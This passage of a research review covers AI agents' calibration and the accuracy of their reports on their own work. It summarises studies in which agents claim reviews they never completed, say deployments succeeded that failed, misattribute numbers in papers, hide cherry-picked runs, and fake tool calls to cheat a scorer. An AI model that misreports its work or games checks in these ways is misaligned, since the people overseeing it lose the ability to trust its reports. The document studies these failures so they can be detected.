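Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the work, the agents' average estimates fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. They fell about as much on tasks that ended in success as on tasks that ended in failure, so a falling estimate gave a developer little reason to stop a task early to save money. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures. Gemini was a partial exception, because its estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

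At the three-quarter mark, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. When it reviewed the finished patches for the same tasks, its average estimate was 61%. The estimate seems to depend heavily on what the reviewer is looking at, since an unfinished attempt contains errors and dead ends that don't appear in the finished patch.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of tasks. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed, and their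 AUROC later fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

The two experiments may disagree because they used different models and tasks. They may also disagree because Barkan's team asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour's team asked a separate agent to read the record. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, because models judged their own patches more leniently in the conversation where they had written them. Several Sonnet models also became much better at telling successes from failures when Barkan's team asked them to reflect on their submitted answers.

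Telling models about their failures helps some of them. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them, and told it the result after each attempt. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made more money, although it didn't get better at telling which ones it could complete.

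### What a bug-finding prompt adds

One coding task was to make a book identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The agent's patch added the identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. The plain reviewer noted that this matched how the program handled other identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that the function that builds the response would still omit the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance of being correct, and the patch did fail.

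A single example can't show whether the prompt helps in general, because a reviewer that lowers every estimate will seem more accurate whenever a patch fails. Kaddour's team therefore calculated how far the estimate dropped between the two reviews of each patch, then averaged the drops separately for patches that passed the tests and patches that failed. A larger average drop for the failed patches would mean that the prompt had added information.

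| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Average drop, failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| AUROC, plain review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

GPT's estimates dropped by almost the same amount in both groups, so the prompt lowered them without helping it tell the groups apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates dropped more for the failed patches, and both models became somewhat better at telling the groups apart. But with so few working patches, these gains could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The OpenLibrary review shows that a bug-finding prompt can uncover a real fault, but how often it does so is still uncertain. The prompt also more than doubled the average cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

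If the only benefit is lower numbers, recalibration gives the same benefit more cheaply. A researcher takes past estimates whose outcomes are known and fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic figure. In a common version, a stated confidence *q* becomes

σ(*a* · ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) + *b*),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result back into a probability. The number *b* moves all the estimates up or down, and *a* spreads them out or squeezes them together. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.6, for example, 90% becomes 65%, 73% becomes 35% and 50% becomes 17%. The order of the estimates stays the same.

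For GPT, similarly recalibrating the plain reviews cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-finding prompt reduced it only to 0.30.

Recalibration can bring the error down to 0.01 even when a model's confidence barely predicts the outcome, because the best fit then has *a* close to zero and every estimate becomes roughly the average success rate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *EmbodiedMonitor*, which asked models controlling a simulated household robot whether each action had brought the task closer to completion. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence in its answers had an AUROC of only 0.53. After recalibration, its calibration error was 0.03%, but its estimates all fell into a single narrow range, so nobody could use them to decide which answers to check.

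Recalibration requires a record of past work with known outcomes, and a developer would probably have to recalibrate again after changing the model or the type of task. A bug-finding prompt is a reasonable substitute when there is no such record, because the developer can check the specific faults it turns up.

Asking more models is a weak safeguard when all of them are too optimistic, because they can agree on a wrong prediction. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

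### Longer reasoning and debate

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models, released between December 2024 and February 2025, on question-answering benchmarks. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, even though they work through a problem at length before they answer.

The team also varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini could reason. On average, longer reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the calibration error fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy barely rose and the calibration error grew. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, though it can produce more persuasive arguments for the model's guess.

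*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem, and found that the later estimate was often better. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after it had worked out an answer, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence followed their accuracy more closely than other models' did, but it used questions with short answers. On multi-step coding tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

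Results were also mixed when Mei and colleagues asked a fresh session to find flaws in the first session's reasoning. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse calibrated. A neutral request to reconsider slightly increased the average calibration error.

Arguing against an opponent doesn't reliably lower a model's confidence either. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 three-round policy debates between ten models. After each speech, the model that gave it privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the average should be 50%. It was 73% after the opening speeches and rose to 83% by the end. At that point, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance in 61.7% of the debates.

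In other debates, each model faced a copy of itself and was told that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The models' average confidence started at 50% but rose to 57%. By then they had read their opponent's earlier arguments, but they had also just written another speech for their own side. An agent defending its patch against a reviewer's objections is in a similar position, so its growing confidence is a poor reason to dismiss the objections.

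### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models are still overconfident on hard tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. The model resolved about 10% of them, which is impressive for unsolved problems, but its average stated chance of success was 62%. This 51-point gap is about as large as Gemini 3 Pro's in the plain reviews of coding tasks. ChatGPT did tend to state higher chances for the conjectures it resolved.

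The gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller on exam-style questions. GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 8 to 16 points on the medical benchmarks in *Jev in Medicine* (2026). But when it stated a confidence between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41% of the time. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers, and below 50% confidence in only 9%.

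Judging whether a text contains hallucinations is closer to auditing. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was overconfident by 18 points and GPT-6 Sol by 16. Luna's confidence only moderately separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67.

There are some signs of improvement. When telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, models tested in June 2026 were overconfident by up to 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

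*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, sometimes putting its score in the mid-90s when it was below 50%, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points. The study was preliminary, and the older pair of models received different prompts from the newer pair. Opus 5 was also correct 96.8% of the time on its first attempts, which left it little room to overestimate. It still overestimated on the source code of the programming language PHP, where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

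Part of any improvement in calibration may come from greater skill at the task. A model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident by 45 points when it solves 35% of the tasks and by 5 points when it solves 75%. Its overconfidence shrinks even though it has become no better at judging its own work. The fairest comparison would give old and new models tasks on which they fail equally often.

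The AUROC has a similar problem, because a model with a better grasp of the task also has more information about whether it was right. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) recommends a measure from psychology that allows for this, meta-*d′* divided by *d′*. *d′* is a score for how well a model separates two kinds of item, such as positive and negative sentences. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the model used all the information it had when rating its confidence. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on three simple language tasks, so their confidence could have been more informative without any improvement in their answers.

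The clearest recent evidence on self-monitoring comes from *EmbodiedMonitor*, which gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 100 simulated robot tasks each. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress. The models reported which requirements they expected to meet, which they had met so far and, at the end, which they had met in total. They also reported how confident they were that each report was exactly right.

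The models' final reports were more accurate than their forecasts, but still overstated what they had completed. In one case the robot dropped a piece of bread, and the model concluded from the robot's empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor. Confidence in the final reports had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.86, well above the figures for the coding agents of early 2026, although the tasks and questions were different. Recalibration reduced the calibration error for all eight models, even on tasks that Yang and colleagues had not used to fit the curve.

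Code from stronger agents may be harder to review. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had several models, including GPT-6 Sol, review patches from 35 agents for 250 issues. On the same issue, the judges were more likely to accept a failed patch from a stronger agent than from a weaker one, probably because the stronger agent's mistakes are less obvious. GPT-6 Sol was also about 39 percentage points more likely to accept a failed patch when no other agent had solved the issue than when all of them had.

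An agent that misjudges its results can also waste later work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared research agents' statements about their experiments with the logged results. On one benchmark, a "speedrun" in which agents tried changes to a training setup, they reported improvements several times more often than they achieved them. Sixty percent of the follow-up experiments built on a gain that wasn't real. Running the same setup twice usually changed the result by more than the agent's modification did, so a few repeat runs would have exposed many of the false gains.

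## Audit reports compared with logs of what the agent did

An agent's report of what it did is easier to test than its stated chances of success, because a single log can prove the report false, while it takes many outcomes to show that the stated chances are too high. The log records every command the agent ran, every file it opened and every result that came back. If an agent reports that it read all 240 files, but the log shows that it received text from only one, the report is false regardless of what the agent intended.

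OverclaimBench (Smyth and colleagues, September 2026), a test of file reviews, compared agents' coverage claims with the output of their commands. A file counted as touched if that output put at least one line unique to the file in the agent's context, meaning the text the model can see. The matching ignored capital letters, punctuation and spacing. The line could come from opening the file or from a text search, but a file name in a directory listing wasn't enough. Some agents also start subagents, which do part of the work and report back, and anything a subagent read counted too.

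### Five file reviews

Three of the five tasks involved code. The agent had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the settings of a cloud infrastructure (100 files) or decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files). In the other two, it had to check 240 mathematical proofs or turn 519 documents about a software team's outstanding work into a plan for the team's next sprint. The researchers planted between one and four errors in each collection. They asked the agent to write a one-page brief and to include how it had scoped its review. All the files together fit into the context window of every proprietary model, so those models didn't have to skip files for lack of space.

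Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of them. Claude Fable 5 did best, touching every file in 47 of its 100 runs. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared what each agent had delivered with the list of files it hadn't touched.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted errors missed |
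|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents misled the reader in 80.4% of the 774 incomplete reviews. They claimed the review was complete in 52.8% and didn't mention that it was incomplete in 27.5%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened 175. One of the 46 it never opened contained the planted error it missed.

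An omission can be harder to spot, because every word of the report may be true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the model never saw the text of 85 of them. In one of its candid reports, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

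Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 96%. The models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 made an explicit false claim in 36 runs but never left a gap in its review unmentioned. Grok 4.6 usually misled by omission, leaving the gap unmentioned 54 times and making eight false claims.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the claim was little guide to how much an agent had read. Smyth and colleagues also judged these claims leniently. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed all 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all. They accepted this report, although the model had received only 57% of the lines. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs.

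### What the skipped files cost

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted errors at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%. Honesty about coverage is evidently not a sign of a thorough review, but it is still useful, because a reader who knows that 113 proofs are unread can send someone to read them.

Differences between the tasks explain part of this result. Admissions were more common in the proof review, whose errors were harder to find than most of the others. The comparison between false claims and complete reviews has the same weakness, because it pools five tasks of unequal difficulty. A group with more runs of a hard task will miss more errors whatever its agents claim, so the 1.8 figure doesn't isolate the effect of overclaiming.

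The link between what the agent read and which errors it found is much stronger. The agent reported 83.2% of planted errors when it had received every line needed to recognise them, and 1.8% when some or all of those lines were missing.

That still leaves about one error in six that agents had in front of them and didn't report. To see why, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. Reports that approved the proof often corrected the faulty step when restating it, without mentioning the change. They also stated that every step had a justification, though the faulty step was the only one that had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the one in the file. Coverage logs don't show this kind of failure, because the text did reach the model.

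### When agents have to delegate

In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents cover more files by splitting them among subagents. They told half of the agents to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and the other half to do everything themselves.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
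| Planted errors reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Requiring the agent to delegate to subagents made its reviews more thorough, and the number of misleading reports fell by a third. But the number of reports that openly admitted a gap also fell, from 66 to 12, so someone who requires subagents has even less reason to assume that the agent will mention what it skipped.

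One possible reason is that the main agent doesn't know its claim is false. A subagent might wrongly report that it read its 40 files, and the main agent might repeat this without having seen the work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (a document about the model's behaviour, released with it) acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase this explains. Another possible reason is that the reviews that stayed incomplete missed only a few files, and a small gap is easier to overlook.

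### How far the rates apply

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the OverclaimBench tasks demanding. They chose large collections with scattered evidence, partly because real projects look like that and partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that reviews only three files may well read all of them. The team refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have made the results worse for Anthropic's models than for others.

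The choice of judge could have the opposite effect, since Claude Opus 4.8 comes from the same family as three of the models it judged. This doesn't affect the 67.9% figure, which a program calculated from the logs. The judge only decided whether the agent's words disclosed the gap. When the team repeated each of these verdicts eight times, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, and most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or just not mentioned the gap. But a judge can be consistently lenient, so while the finding that most incomplete reviews are misleading is well supported, the difference between Opus 5 (59%) and the three GPT-5.6 models (94% together) is less certain.

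If models behave better when they suspect a test, the rates in ordinary use would be higher than these. The team kept its prompts neutral to reduce that risk, but evidence from real projects is a better guide to ordinary use.

### Reports from real coding work

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had published their logs. With the help of GPT-5.4, they found 16,118 episodes in which something went wrong and the developer objected. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had failed.

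This figure is a share of developers' objections, so it is weak evidence of how many sessions contain a false report. Developers can't object to a false report they haven't noticed, and some who notice one will fix the problem without comment. Agents corrected themselves unprompted in 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned misreporting. False reports may still have become less common overall, because objections as a whole became rarer. The increase in share was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked at command-line tools and code editors separately. Misreporting is more common in command-line sessions, and most of those sessions date from late in the period, so the trend may partly reflect a change in the tools people use.

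Counting the false reports that nobody challenged requires checking reports at random. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with 435 reports from one of the same collections, comparing the claims in each report with the log up to that point. In 37.24% of the reports, the log contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. This standard is broader than overclaiming because it also covers cases where the agent presents a guess about the cause of a bug as established.

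The same researchers sorted 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them. Only 13 (3.8%) were about whether or when the agent had done something. In 69.3%, the agent had done real work but overstated what the work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong code repository, so the requested update never arrived. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that belonged to the previous version. Searching the log would have confirmed that the tests, the push and the health check happened, even though the conclusions the agents drew from them were false.

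OverclaimBench and these sessions therefore measure different faults. The difference may be smaller than it appears from the 3.8% figure, because users soon notice when a feature doesn't work but might never notice that the agent didn't read a file.

Claims of success deserve more suspicion than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents create or improve other agents, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the log, and all nine said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported results for its finished program on two examples, but it had never run the file it delivered.

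An AI reviewer can do much of the work of comparing a report with the log if it is given specific checks. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims in the reports. With no further guidance, it detected 60% of them, and 21% of its flags were false. When it went through each report claim by claim, using checks based on faults the researchers had found earlier, it detected 87%, and 9% of its flags were false. The researchers used their own annotations as the ground truth, and these may miss some of the same faults that the model misses.

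Developers have also begun to measure false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Each company audits its own models and chooses its own definitions, so outsiders can't easily compare their results with each other or with those from OverclaimBench.

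### Real numbers in the wrong place

A further problem with reports on research is that most readers never see the log. *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers, and its organisers released the agents' working files. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, assessed the 135 resulting papers for research integrity and passed 21.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to trace 211 reported results from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. They traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning they were real numbers that belonged to something else, and six appeared nowhere in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed, though people tend to describe such failures as fabrication.

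One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its new method, but in the files this number was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another credited its method with a score that the baseline had achieved. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Even the six numbers missing from the files don't prove fabrication, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

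The distinction matters to an auditor because the obvious test, searching the agent's files for the number, will find it even if it is misattributed. In this sample, that test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the number's label in the file. For example, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matches an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them.

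Of the 85 results that the program certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. But it certified only about a third of all traceable results. Most of the results it didn't certify were also traceable, so an auditor who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised nearly all the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

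GPT-6 Astra judged the benchmark's papers and also wrote the best-scoring ones, passing 11 of its own 15. That looks suspicious given the experiments on self-preference, but the certifying program, which uses no language model, supports the ranking. It certified 76% of the results in the four Astra papers it could check, and between 8% and 17% for seven of the other eight agents. Claude Opus 5.5 also rated OpenAI's agents best when it regraded 30 of the papers, though it passed 12 of them, compared with Astra's six. The order of the agents seems fairly robust, but the pass rate seems much less so.

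A paper can mislead even if every number in it is correctly sourced. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of the human technique's gain. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that the rules did not allow.

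Picking the best of many similar runs makes random variation look like a gain. An auditor can detect this only with the logs of all the runs, including those the paper leaves out.

Audits are less reliable still when the auditor is another agent that reads only a summary, because it can't detect what the summary leaves out. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. One paper was accepted at a conference for AI-written research, and the other three attempts failed along the way. The agents repeatedly announced success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluation stage, where an agent relied on report files written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. An agent then described the work in the paper as "the first ever paper" in its field, regardless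 of the results. Four attempts with 2025 models can't show how often this happens.

### Why agents might report work they didn't do

A popular explanation for false claims of completeness is the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader (a test, a person or another model) rewards the attempts that look successful. When a task is easy, a model that reports the work done has usually done it. But a long and tedious task takes far more effort to do than to report as done. If the grader can't tell whether the model did the work, it rewards a false report as much as a true one. A report that admits a gap might even score lower than a false claim of completeness, and training would then teach the model to hide gaps. Smyth and colleagues take the idea from Ryan Greenblatt, who describes agents that aim for "apparent success".

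The same behaviour could also arise with a good grader. If the training tasks were all so easy that the model always did what it reported, training would not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. Developers would need to fix a poor grader by having it check the log, but to fix this problem they would need training tasks hard enough that some attempts fall short.

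OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. They also cite a report by the evaluation group METR that agents cheat more on its hardest tasks. Yang and colleagues mention a model trained to simulate the responses of software tools. It learned to insert assurances of success because they raised its scores, but its predictions became no more accurate.

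Other evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards favour working code over honest reporting because code is easier to measure. That would fit the trend in their data, but so would the change in tools. Trehan and Chopra believe that models learn to be too optimistic when developers reward them for being agreeable, but they didn't test this.

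OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking, a successor to o3, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which OpenAI says reduced the false claims. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a possible one. But nobody knows what the rate would have been without this training, so the result is weak evidence against it.

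None of the studies of agents' reports described here tested how changing the reward affects the number of false reports, so they can't separate the effect of rewards from simpler causes, such as a main agent that trusts its subagents. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models, some with a grader that reads only the final report and some with a grader that compares it with the log, and then counting the false reports from each group.

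Yang and colleagues point out that a grader that only penalises false claims would reward agents for saying as little as possible, so they propose comparing accurate reports with both vague and exaggerated ones. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Agents may also tamper with the log. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. It found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. According to Smyth and colleagues, those agents had expected the scorer to read their logs.

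## How often flags are false, measured with planted errors and clean copies

Researchers measure how often a reviewer misses bugs or reports ones that don't exist by planting errors in some copies of a piece of work and leaving another copy unchanged. A log can't establish either, though it can show that the reviewer opened a file. The altered copies give the detection rate, and the clean copy shows how often the reviewer objects to something that is fine. The original work may contain errors of its own, so a flag on the clean copy can be correct, and someone has to check whether each one is right.

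### Thirty papers with 357 planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They made three altered copies of each paper and put four errors in each copy: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a "general issue", such as a contradiction between two sections. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Twelve errors per paper would make 360, but one paper had too few equations for the three mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

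A language model proposed the edits. A program accepted an edit only if the text to be replaced occurred exactly once in the source and the paper still compiled. In one abstract, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140, while the body still listed 14. In another paper, a sum became a product. One citation error turned a well-known upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons into a lower limit.

Twelve reviewers then read the papers. Eight of them were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, each counted once for each of two prompts. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. Three more reviewers were publicly available systems. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built. It has separate modules for the four types of error, and it downloads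 cited papers, recalculates numbers and checks equations with computer algebra.

Three models from different developers decided by majority whether a review had mentioned each planted error. The table gives average detection rates, leaving out two small open-weight reviewers that found less than 3% of the errors.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
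|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General issues | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row, but the detection rate didn't always rise steadily between those levels. For general issues, they did worst on the clear errors, which included references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. The subtle errors included easily spotted typos, such as "affect" for "effect".

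Citation errors were the hardest to find, probably because a reviewer often has to read the cited paper to notice them. Skepthical always does this, and it found 46.7% of them in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers too, but it never did. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models have memorised enough of that literature to detect many false citations without looking them up.

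Detection rates depended on both the model and the prompt. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The long prompt raised Claude Code's detection rate in astrophysics from 28.8% to 61.0%. Claude Code wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check the papers under the long prompt and none under the short one. The highest detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics, by Skepthical, and 81.1% in machine learning, by GPT-5.5 with the long prompt.

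### False flags cluster in mathematics

To count false flags, the team had a model extract the definite claims from each review of a clean copy, leaving out vague or debatable remarks, and sort them by type. An adjudicator then classified each claim as a confirmed problem, clearly false or ambiguous.

In astrophysics, every reviewer except the two small open-weight ones had a false-positive share below 9%. In machine learning, most were below 10%, but the three models with the long prompt had shares from 11.5% to 22.7%.

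The share of flags that were false differed widely between lenses. Across the stronger reviewers, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags for general issues. Mathematics accounted for half of all false positives in both fields, though it must have been a small part of the reviews. For example, suppose a reviewer raises 100 flags and 10 are false, five of them about mathematics. If 67% of its mathematics flags are false, it raised only seven or eight mathematics flags in total.

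GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 91.1% of the planted mathematical errors in machine learning, more than any other reviewer, so the false flags weren't simply due to poor mathematical ability. The contrast with general issues may be partly due to how common real problems of each kind are. Almost any paper has an unclear passage or a missing detail, so a reviewer that looks for general issues will find real ones even in a clean copy. Wrong equations are presumably rarer in a finished paper, so a larger share of the flags for them will be false.

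The wording of the prompt also affects the number of false mathematics flags. The team tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error but gave little advice on how to look for them. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5's detection rate was 68.9% with this short prompt and 61.3% with the long one. But 17.1% of its flags were false with the short prompt, compared with 3.4% with the long one, and most of the extra false flags were mathematical.

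### Who adjudicated the mathematics flags

Skepthical's own mathematics module classified the mathematics flags as true or false, even though Skepthical was one of the systems being compared. This probably made Skepthical's false-positive shares, 2.8% and 4.0%, too low, because any flag its mathematics module raises has already passed much the same check.

That problem affects the ranking of the reviewers more than the clustering, which combines the flags of many systems. The clustering results would be skewed if the module often called real errors false. Skepthical's astrophysics reviews found 31 planted mathematical errors, but the section written by the mathematics module identified only seven of them. Models reading the paper as a whole found the other 24. Finding an error is harder than checking one that somebody has pointed out, so these counts don't give the module's error rate when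 it judges flags, but they do show that it can overlook real mistakes. If it also fails to confirm real mistakes that others have flagged, the figures of 30% and 67% are too high.

The 3% for general issues is uncertain for a different reason, which is that the three models judging those flags often disagreed. The correlation between any two judges' votes was 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review had found a planted error. Ambiguous flags also count towards the total but not as false, which lowers the share of false flags. Some of the gap between the two lenses may therefore arise because this panel was less ready to call a flag false than the other lens's adjudicator.

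There were too few human checks to settle this. Nobody checked the false positives by hand, and one of the researchers checked the detections for only one astrophysics paper. Working without seeing the panel's verdicts, the researcher agreed with 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a reviewer with a detection that the researcher rejected, so the measured detection rates may be slightly too high.

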